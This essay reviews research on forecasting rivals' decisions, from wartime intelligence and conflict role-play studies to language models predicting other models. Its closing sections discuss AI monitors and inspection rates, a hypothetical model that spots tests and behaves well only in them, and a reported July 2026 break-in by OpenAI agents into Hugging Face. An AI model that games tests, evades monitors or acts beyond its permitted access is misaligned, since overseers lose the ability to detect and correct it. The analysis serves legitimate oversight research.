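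Whaley also treated lopsided casualties as a clue that surprise or deception had occurred, which makes it harder to use his cases to measure the effects of surprise. And a list of battles leaves out attacks that commanders called off because the enemy had seen through the plan.

Even an accurate success rate would not show that deceivers are cleverer than their victims. The attacker chooses the time and place and needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to consider every possibility.

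### Successes that began with the rival's secrets

The best-known intelligence successes of the Second World War depended on access. Ultra was the British name for intelligence from enemy ciphers, especially those of the German Enigma machine. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines its Atlantic submarines used, and British codebreakers could not read the submarines' messages again until December. The people who tracked the submarines had the same ability and experience as before, but became much less certain where the submarines were. (Allied shipping losses also rose in 1942, but partly because American coastal shipping was poorly protected, so they don't measure the effect of losing Ultra.)

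In December 1944 German commanders kept their plans for an offensive in the Ardennes largely off the radio, and the Allies, who still had Ultra intelligence from decrypted German messages, were unprepared.

The Battle of Midway can be compared with the attack on Pearl Harbor six months earlier. By May 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japanese naval messages, which mentioned a coming attack on a place called "AF". They suspected that AF was Midway Island, but some officials in Washington doubted it. So the Americans told Midway to report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. American carriers were waiting when the Japanese fleet arrived, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

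The trick with the water plant was clever, but the Americans needed intercepted messages both to know what to ask and to read the answer. American analysts can hardly have become much more intelligent in six months. The biggest change was that they could now read the messages of the navy planning the attack, rather than those of diplomats who knew nothing about it.

In the Double-Cross system, the British security service MI5 caught German spies in Britain and used them to send false reports to Germany. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, these agents helped persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. Three days after the landings, one of them reported that Normandy was a diversion, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

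Bacon's *Second World War Deception* examines six Allied operations and finds seven reasons why deception worked so well, including control of all the enemy's key sources of information and good intelligence about how the enemy was reacting. The British could read German messages to see whether Germany believed a lie, then adjust the next one. German commanders already thought Calais was the most likely target, so the British did not have to change their minds.

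Breaking Enigma took great intelligence, so reasoning and access to secrets are not entirely separate. But the codebreakers applied most of that intelligence to a machine that could not change its behaviour in response to their theories. Once they had broken the cipher, a less gifted reader could learn the enemy's plans from the messages.

### Right about the attack, wrong about the war

The US warning before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a more recent success. American officials began warning allied governments in autumn 2021 and repeated the warning in public for months. Commercial satellite pictures showed Russian troops near the border, so the dispute was mainly about whether President Vladimir Putin intended to use them.

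French intelligence doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but Putin invaded anyway. Kent's staff had made almost exactly the same mistake in 1962.

American officials reportedly had detailed intelligence on Russia's war plans, which suggests that access explains much of the difference between the American and French assessments. But the Americans shared a good deal of that intelligence with their allies, so the French error may have been partly one of judgment.

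American forecasts of how the war would go were much worse. Officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and Shapira lists the United States as well as Russia among those surprised by Ukraine's resilience. Analysts could learn from Russia's plans what Putin meant to do, but not whether it would work, because he was wrong about that himself. To forecast how Ukraine would fight, they had to judge morale, leadership and competence, which they could not look up in a secret document.

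### Are such failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts gave the best-known argument that strategic intelligence failures are inevitable in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that better organisation cannot prevent them, because many of their causes are dilemmas with no solution.

Betts starts from the premise that the evidence is too ambiguous to allow certainty. Wohlstetter's account of Cuba supports him. The ships that carried the missiles had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, which suggested a bulky but light cargo. Analysts noticed this, but assumed that the Soviet Union was using timber ships because they were the easiest to spare. Wohlstetter points out that people can nearly always explain away an awkward fact by adjusting some other belief.

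But services can sometimes reduce the ambiguity. General Joseph Carroll, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, put together three or four clues, including an anti-aircraft site in an odd place. The flight he requested over the area found the missiles. Evidence is also not always ambiguous. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* reports the view of Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett that US intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise these warnings because they were pursuing other policies.

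Betts argues that ambiguous evidence leads to ambivalent judgments. An honest analyst hedges, and leaders can read into the forecast whatever they prefer. Kent argued that analysts must commit to a judgment, because a planner cannot use a list of possibilities. But Smith reports that since at least the mid-1990s, American leaders have increasingly asked for such lists, including outcomes that are unlikely but serious.

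Betts also argues that reforms weaken over time. After 1973, Israel had officers argue against the prevailing view and encouraged its agencies to challenge one another's assumptions. Bar believes these reforms improved Israeli assessments, but they did not prevent the surprise of 2023. That fits Betts's claim, although nobody knows how many surprises the reforms prevented in the fifty years between.

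Betts also argues that the worst failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He concludes that intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure. Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, objects to this broad use of the term. Leaders are free to disregard what analysts tell them, and Gomez does not see why that should count as a failure of intelligence. The two disagree more about who is to blame than about what happens. On both accounts, a service can predict a rival correctly without its country benefiting.

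Betts argues that the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointing someone to argue the opposite case, are impractical or create new problems. Smith is more hopeful about structured techniques, such as listing one's assumptions or comparing rival hypotheses against the evidence, but offers no data on how much they help. Wohlstetter suggests relying less on prediction. In 1962 the United States had a range of graded responses ready, starting with a naval blockade, so it could act before it was certain what the Soviet Union would do.

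Even if some intelligence failures are inevitable, as Betts concludes, a better service may still have fewer of them. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, questions whether warnings should be sorted into successes and failures at all, and proposes a more detailed classification.

### Forecasts that nobody counted

None of these cases measures how intelligent the two sides were. Israel had far more money and technology than Hamas, but nobody tested whether its analysts reasoned better than Hamas's planners. The cases therefore cannot show how much a modest advantage in reasoning helps. In the closest comparisons, before and after the loss of Ultra and between Pearl Harbor and Midway, the people were roughly the same but the information they had changed.

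Failures are also easier to find than successes, because commissions investigate disasters, while services often keep their successes secret to protect their sources. Gomez mentions a 1990 American estimate that Yugoslavia would break up violently, which was correct but had no apparent effect on policy.

Kent wrote that his colleagues had been right in hundreds of cases, and his office produced between 50 and 80 estimates a year. But he gave no count of the errors, and the Cuban estimate contained no numerical probability for the missiles. If analysts give each of 50 events a 10% chance, about five should happen, and each will look like a blunder. To tell bad luck from bad judgment, someone would have to record the probabilities in advance and score them all against what happened, as researchers have since done with other political forecasts.

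## Do experts forecast rivals' decisions better when accuracy is scored?

*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested forecasters on eight real conflicts that were already over, so their predictions could be scored without waiting years for the outcomes. The conflicts were either obscure or easy to disguise. Forecasters read a short description of each one and chose, from three to six options, the decision they thought the parties had reached.

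The experts included specialists in relevant fields, such as industrial relations, and people who studied conflict or forecasting. They made 106 forecasts, and 32% were right. Students with no special knowledge made 169, and 29% were right. Random choices would have been right 28% of the time.

More experience didn't make experts more accurate. Those with less than five years' experience in conflict management were right in 36% of their forecasts, and those with more were right in 29%. People who came to Green and Armstrong's talks had expected experts to be right 45% of the time.

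In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green gave the same conflicts to game theorists and to students who acted out the parties' roles. The last two columns of the table show the two groups' results. All figures are percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students | Experts | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
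| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 5 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Hostile takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company argues over new plants | 33 | 29 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 44 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
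| Iraq and Syria near war over water | 33 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 68 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 29 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

The experts' accuracy ranged from 0% for the takeover to 73% for the nurses' strike, and the students tended to find the same conflicts easy or hard. With so few forecasts, the experts' true advantage over the students could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to +14 percentage points, so a large advantage is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

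The disguises also prevented experts from using what they knew about the people involved. A union negotiator who has faced the same manager for ten years might do much better than a specialist who reads two pages about a stranger.

### Acting out the dispute

In a role-play, each student read about one role and adopted it, then read about the conflict. Groups with one student in each role acted out the dispute, usually for an hour or less. For the nurses' strike, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, and 18 of the 22 groups reached the same agreement as the real parties.

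Role-players forecast more accurately than students, experts and game theorists in all eight conflicts. If role-players and game theorists were equally accurate, the chance of the role-players winning all eight comparisons would be one in 256. The role-players' most common forecast was right for seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists' most common forecast was right for three.

Green's first study, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), describes a company that used role-play to forecast its rivals' decisions. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, acted out how the new companies would behave. The executives ignored the results because they were so far from what they believed. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened and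 that game theory had been no help. This is only one manager's recollection, but it suggests that a company may find a good forecast of its rivals hard to believe.

Experts can also do better by comparing a conflict with similar ones from the past. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts described similar conflicts they knew of, and an administrator derived a forecast from what they wrote. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Experts who could think of at least two similar conflicts, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time. So experience may help after all, provided that it is the right experience and that the expert uses it systematically. (Those experts may also have been better forecasters for other reasons.)

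### Why thinking about a conflict may not be enough

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested whether seeing the conflict from the other side could explain the role-players' success. They asked people to put themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. Students were right in 33% of these forecasts, and naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, in 31%. Chance was again 28%. When groups acted out the same nine conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

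The benefit therefore seems to come from the interaction. In a dispute, each side responds to the other's last move, so a forecaster has to predict a long chain of responses. Green and Armstrong cite research showing that people treat their best guess about each early step as if it were certain. Suppose a dispute has four steps and a forecaster has a 70% chance of guessing each one correctly. The chance of guessing all four correctly is 0.7⁴, or 24%, but the forecaster may feel nearly as sure of the ending as of the first step.

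A role-player decides only what to do next, after seeing what the other side did, so she doesn't have to predict the whole chain of moves. If she misunderstands an offer or takes offence at it, the dispute continues from there, as a real one would.

Playing a role also biases people, which can make their forecasts more accurate when the real parties are biased too. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which people read the same material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Their estimates differed depending on whether they expected to represent the complainant or the defendant. A neutral forecaster may reason better than either party but predict them less accurately because he or she doesn't share their biases.

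Role-plays involve more people, about six on average in Green's first study, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Pooling the game theorists' forecasts did not make them accurate, and working together did not help the experts who used analogies.

### Was the comparison fair?

Game theorists did better than role-players in one of the six conflicts in Green's first study. They were right 84% of the time, against 76% for role-players. In that conflict, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers. Armstrong excluded it in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. Role-players were right 64% of the time and game theorists 37% across all six conflicts, compared with 61% and 28% across the remaining five. The exclusion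 therefore widened the role-players' lead from 27 to 33 percentage points.

Some game theorists objected that their methods suit only certain kinds of conflict. In reply, Green looked for the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast, and added three new conflicts. Game theorists were right about these 39% of the time, better than before, but role-players were right 63% of the time. Green acknowledged that game theorists might still do better in some types of conflict.

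It is also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Green had emailed 558 people, mostly members of game theory societies, and 21 sent back forecasts. They typically spent less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students rated the experts' explanations from 0 to 10 for their use of game theory, and the average rating was 2.2. Green pointed out that the experts knew he was testing game theory and were free to use it, and that those who took longer were no more accurate. Even so, he agreed that he had tested game theorists rather than formal game-theoretic models.

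A more basic objection is that someone must understand a conflict well before designing a role-play of it. According to a blog review of the debate, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), the economist Gary Bolton thinks this requires game theory. Green and Armstrong's materials show that it doesn't require a formal model, but choosing the parties, their aims and the possible outcomes is a large part of analysing any game. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible outcomes after the conflict had ended. Someone forecasting a live dispute would have to write that list without knowing which details mattered.

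Armstrong was also hardly neutral. He had promoted role-playing for years, and much of the role-play data came from his earlier studies. He disclosed that he had promised Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would publish the first paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green argued that none of the published criticisms threatened his conclusion and said it would be valuable for supporters of game theory to repeat the study.

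The results are fairly strong evidence that general expertise is little help in predicting how a dispute between strangers will end. They are weaker evidence about near-equal opponents, because nobody measured the forecasters' intelligence and none of the forecasters was a party to the conflict, so no opponent was trying to anticipate them.

### Does intelligence help with world events?

The Good Judgment Project did measure forecasters' intelligence. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the project, which was part of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as North Korea testing a nuclear device by a certain date or a ratings agency downgrading Greece's debt.

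The tournament used the *Brier score*, which measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. Fluid intelligence, measured with a Raven-type matrix test, correlated at −0.23 with the Brier score, so people with higher test scores tended to forecast more accurately. If both measures follow a bell curve, a forecaster who scores one standard deviation higher on the test than another will be more accurate about 57% of the time.

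That is close to the modest advantage that more able students had in Gill and Prowse's guessing game. The correlation might be larger in the general population, because the volunteers were more intelligent than average and so varied less in intelligence.

How often forecasters updated their predictions mattered more, with a correlation of −0.49. Updating takes judgement, but it also means following the news and using newer information, so part of what looks like superior foresight is diligence.

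Training and teamwork helped too, and the evidence for them is better because the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to them. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. A team can share news and arguments, so its advantage combines better information with better reasoning.

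The project's best forecasters, called superforecasters, became famous for reportedly beating intelligence analysts by 30%. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the Institute for Progress, traced this claim to an unpublished study in which the difference was 35%. The study had used a better method to combine the superforecasters' predictions than to combine the analysts'. A fair comparison put the superforecasters ahead by only 10%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

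It is still surprising that analysts with access to secrets did no better than members of the public. One possible reason is that few questions depended on a secret the analysts had. Reading a rival's messages helps most when the rival has already made a decision and is hiding it, as Japan was before Midway. It helps much less with forecasting an election or a credit rating.

### How accurate are intelligence analysts?

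*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good if events that analysts call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is good if analysts give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

The Canadian analysts did very well on both. Their main fault was underconfidence. They gave less extreme probabilities than their knowledge justified, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

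The analysts' task was very different from the one Green and Armstrong set, which may be why the results look opposite. The analysts worked on countries they followed every day and could choose which forecasts to make, and some of those forecasts were easy. Green and Armstrong's experts read a brief description of an unfamiliar dispute and had to choose among outcomes that were all fairly plausible.

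### A good score can hide a useless warning

None of these scores for world events separates a rival's deliberate choices from other events. A ratings agency makes a deliberate choice when it downgrades a country's debt, but it gains nothing by surprising forecasters, whereas a government planning an attack often does.

The game of surprise attack from the previous section shows why this matters. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes in one month out of twenty. An analyst who says 5% every month is perfectly calibrated, and has an average Brier score of

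$$0.05 \times (0.05 - 1)^2 + 0.95 \times (0.05 - 0)^2 = 0.0475$$

This score is far better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. But she gives the same forecast before an attack as in any other month, so she never provides a useful warning.

To measure skill at predicting rivals, researchers would need to score questions about rivals' choices separately and compare the results with a simple forecast based on how often such choices happen. Mellers and colleagues' correlation of −0.23 pools many kinds of question. It could be weaker for an adversary's decisions, because the adversary may be hiding them, or stronger, because predicting them takes more reasoning.

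The conflicts Green and Armstrong used are closer to the case of a strategic opponent, since each ended with decisions by parties who wanted different things. But those parties had already acted, so they could not respond to the forecasts.

### AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with people on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have read the answers. In October 2025 it reported an average Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster would get these scores by always assigning a probability of about 72% or 68%, respectively, to what actually happens. The best models already scored better than the general public.

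The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how models compare with people now.

ForecastBench does not isolate an adversary's decisions either. It takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from data on share prices, economic conditions and armed conflict. A typical conflict question is whether a country will have more violent incidents in the coming month than its monthly average over the past year. A model can answer that well from how violence there tends to rise and fall, without predicting what any particular commander will do.

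## How well can one AI system predict another?

A language model can react to being forecast, unlike a monthly count of violent incidents. How well one model can predict another depends partly on how many steps ahead each reasons, and researchers have measured this with the same kinds of games they use to study people.

### How deeply do language models reason about opponents?

In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 play 15 small games against each other for 30 rounds each, then estimated each model's level of reasoning from its choices. The average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in a level-*k* model, and from 0.44 to 1.25 in a cognitive hierarchy. Camerer's median for people was about 1.5. GPT-4o reasoned more deeply than the smaller GPT-4o mini (1.10 against 0.74 in the level-*k* model), but letting both see all the earlier rounds closed more than half of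 this gap (1.18 against 1.03).

The test probably understates what these models could do, because they had to reply with a single number and could not work anything out in writing. Each model's level hardly changed between opponents, although its payoffs varied considerably.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average, larger versions generally chose lower numbers, but the largest chose 44.4 nearly every time, which is higher than a level-1 player's 33.3. In a ten-round game about contributing to a shared pot, people contribute less as the rounds go on, but models of every size kept their contributions about the same or raised them slightly. Teo concludes that a model's size sets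 its level, and that the model stays at that level instead of revising its view of the other players.

A newer test, from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026), distinguishes many more steps of reasoning. It uses four games in which each extra step leads to a different choice, up to nine or ten steps. In one game, a player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points, plus 24 more for naming exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 more for exactly one less. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

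Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They either told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned or gave it 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models made exactly the right choice, from the worst of the four to the best:

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Given 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| The number game above | 49–91% | 81–91% |
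| A five-player version of it | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| An auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Claiming shares of 20 points | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude had the lowest score in every game when told the level, because beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short, though the steps it did take were correct. Gemma and Qwen, which have only about 30 billion parameters, did better, so depth in this test did not simply follow general capability. All four models could still reason far beyond the one or two steps typical of people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that this is possible because computing budget, context length and training limit a model's depth, whereas working memory and attention limit a person's.

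The models did much worse in two of the games when they had to work from past moves. Some of the choices marked wrong may have been sensible, though. The opponents' moves included random errors, and Zhang and Sarkar counted only the best reply to an error-free opponent as correct. In the auction, where most choices were within one level of the correct one, bidding slightly more against an erratic rival could well be profitable.

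The models' mistakes against level-0 opponents are harder to excuse, because the models correctly stated what the opponent would do and then reasoned several steps past the best reply. Many of Carpenter's students also made good forecasts and failed to use them.

### What people expect of a language model

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the guessing game in groups of three, with a target of two-thirds of the average. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. (They faced the models after several rounds against each other, so practice may explain part of the change.)

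Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone shared the prize, even though players have nothing to gain from cooperation in this game.

Both models chose 50, so the students who chose 0 had made a very bad forecast. They still won because the target was 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

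This experiment used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Newer models are closer to what the students expected. Teo cites an experiment in which frontier models chose about 18 where people chose about 37.

### Does a stronger model predict a weaker one?

A more direct test is to train one model to predict another. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their answer to a given prompt. For each comparison, they trained a different model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted it.

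GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama 70B less accurately (31.8%) than Llama predicted GPT-4o (36.6%). This doesn't show that Llama was the better forecaster, because the two models may not be equally easy to predict. Both models predicted themselves more accurately than they predicted each other, Llama at 48.5% and GPT-4o at 49.4%. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain these results, since accuracy levelled off as Binder's group added more.

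Binder and colleagues concluded that models have access to facts about themselves that an outsider can't learn from their behaviour. But models predicted their own long answers poorly, and were no better than outsiders at predicting when they would give in to a user's opinion.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) proposed another explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*: a model predicts itself well because it is good at predicting anything similar to itself. They tested 21 models on pairs of sentences. For each pair, they measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If models had special access to themselves, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start.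 They found no such effect, and the similarity between two models was enough to explain how well one model's answers matched the other's probabilities.

Song's models were not trained to predict their own behavior, so the result does not directly refute Binder's. But it suggests that a forecaster may benefit from resembling its target as well as from being more intelligent. If so, some near-equal opponents would be easier to predict than much weaker opponents of a different kind.

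*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of an answer and the choice a model would make in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. The other models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, so the result could come from the predictor's similarity to the target or from the other models' lack of information.

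Several newer studies gave the outsider the same information as the target, and the target's advantage mostly disappeared:

- In *The Quine Test* (2026), a description of a model predicted its behaviour equally well whether the model itself or an observer wrote it.
- *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) reports that a model was at most marginally more accurate about its own forecasts than about another model's.
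- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen to explain behaviour and found no consistent advantage when they explained their own.
- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no systematic advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were right.

These studies used different tasks from Binder's, and a model may still have special access to small details of its next answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's result could come from a model running the computation it would perform anyway, without observing its own workings.

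*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how closely predictions of models' behaviour correlated with what the models went on to do. When models predicted their own behaviour from an abstract description, the correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when they could read a record of their past behaviour, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. In this rough comparison, the record added 0.15 and changing the forecaster added about 0.10. The second gain may come from greater ability, but the study was not designed to compare stronger and weaker forecasters, and even 0.28 is a weak correlation.

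### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

In the studies so far, the target gained nothing by being unpredictable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put language models in direct competition and scored their forecasts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

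On every turn, each model forecast the other's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these, giving 450 to a first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
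|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The ranking by forecasting accuracy matches the ranking by wins, but with only three models this could easily be a coincidence. The accuracy ranking doesn't match general capability, since GPT-5.2 was newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4. The models also faced different opponents. Gemini was probably the hardest to predict, because its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with over 70% for the other two. Yet Gemini made the largest errors, even though it mostly had to forecast the two more consistent models.

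When Claude played GPT-5.2, Claude won all three games without a deadline and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. Without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its opponents learned to expect this. With a deadline approaching and defeat otherwise certain, it escalated sharply. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war.

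Gemini had an accurate record of GPT-5.2's habits but did not allow for how the deadline changed GPT-5.2's incentives. Better reasoning could have helped, because both sides knew the deadline and the score. A low average error also hid the mistake, much as a forecaster can have a good Brier score without giving useful warning of a surprise attack.

The models sometimes assumed that their rivals thought as they did. Once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude often went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2, which usually did what it announced, attributed this to poor self-control, while Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. Kent's analysts made a similar mistake about Khrushchev.

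### Copies, reruns and tests

Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know how a language model will respond can run it. A forecaster can't do this with a human rival. With a copy of the model and the input it is about to receive, even a much weaker forecaster could predict its answer. This information advantage requires access and computing power but very little intelligence.

Random sampling limits how well a copy of a model can predict what the model will do. A language model normally chooses each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two runs on the same input can give different answers. Suppose a model attacks in 70% of runs. Twenty runs would show this to within about 20 percentage points, and a thousand to within about three. But the best single forecast is that the model will attack, which will be wrong 30% of the time. To predict each choice exactly,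 an opponent would also need the random numbers used in sampling. If the model mixes its actions in equilibrium proportions, the opponent gains nothing by learning those proportions.

The copy also needs the right input, which in a contest may include private messages or hidden cards. Running the model on similar situations is a poor substitute. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the results from invented scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with the behaviour they were supposed to predict, though the correlation was 0.56 for one category, misconduct by models acting as agents.

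If each rival has a copy of the other, the problem of Holmes and Moriarty returns, because each side's simulation would have to include the other side's simulation, and so on without end. In practice, one side would have to stop simulating first, so greater computing power might help.

A forecaster without a copy of a model may still be able to send it thousands of questions. The answers provide far more data than any person could supply, and a simple program can count the habits they show. Intelligence matters more for choosing the questions and for working out from the answers what the model will do in untested situations.

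Tests can also produce misleading forecasts if the model can distinguish them from real games. Suppose a model betrays its partner in 20% of real games, but recognises three quarters of tests and always cooperates in those. It will betray its partner in only 5% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 20%. Spotting tests and making them convincing both take some ability, so a modest advantage for either the model or the forecaster could change the result.

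## What does this imply for AI systems that monitor other AI systems?

A developer who can't forecast when a model will misbehave may still be able to catch it misbehaving. Developers often give this job to a *monitor*, an AI system that inspects another AI system's work and flags misconduct. A monitor that reads a program another model has written only has to recognise what is wrong with the program, not predict when the model will misbehave. Similarly, a ticket inspector who checks enough tickets can catch passengers travelling without one, even if he can't guess who they are beforehand.

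### Inspecting at random

Suppose an AI system gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *L* if the overseer catches it. The overseer inspects each piece of work with probability *p*, and an inspection detects a violation with probability *d*. On average, a violation then earns the system

$$(1 - pd)\,g - pd\,L$$

Violating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means if

$$p \ge \frac{g}{d\,(g+L)}$$

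With *g* = 1, *L* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, inspecting 20% of the work is enough, even though the monitor misses half of the violations it looks at. The overseer doesn't have to predict what the system will do. She can even announce the 20% in advance, as a player in a zero-sum game can announce her probabilities, provided the system can't tell which pieces of work she will pick.

In the game of surprise attack, the defender couldn't commit to a rate of alerts, so attacks had to stay frequent enough to make alerts worthwhile. A developer can commit to an inspection rate by setting it in software and not changing it.

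The monitor's ability matters because it affects *d*. An overseer can compensate for a weaker monitor by inspecting more of the work. If the monitor detects 25% of the violations in the work it inspects, the overseer has to inspect 40% of the work, and at 12.5% it has to inspect 80%. Below 10%, even inspecting everything is not enough.

False alarms raise the required inspection rate, because they penalise honest work too. If an inspection wrongly flags honest work with probability *f*, and the system loses *L* each time, the rate has to be at least *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*) − *fL*). If *f* is 10%, the required rate rises from 20% to 24%. A monitor that flags half of all work regardless of content has no deterrent effect at any inspection rate.

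These figures assume a good deal about the monitored system:

- It weighs gains against losses. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that breaks a rule through confusion or habit.
- It loses something when the overseer catches it. Retraining or shutdown is a loss only to a system with aims that these would frustrate, and nobody knows what number to put on *L* for a language model.
- It has roughly the right idea of *p* and *d*. Like Khrushchev in 1962, it will act on its own estimate of the risk.
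- It has only a modest amount to gain. If an undetected violation were worth 100 and *L* stayed at 9, the monitor would have to catch 92% of violations even if it inspected everything.

If deterrence fails, inspecting 20% of the work with a monitor that detects half of violations will catch only 10% of them.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors Astra, its most capable public model at the time, whenever the model uses tools. The inspection rate is then 100%, so the outcome depends only on *d*. But coverage can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running.

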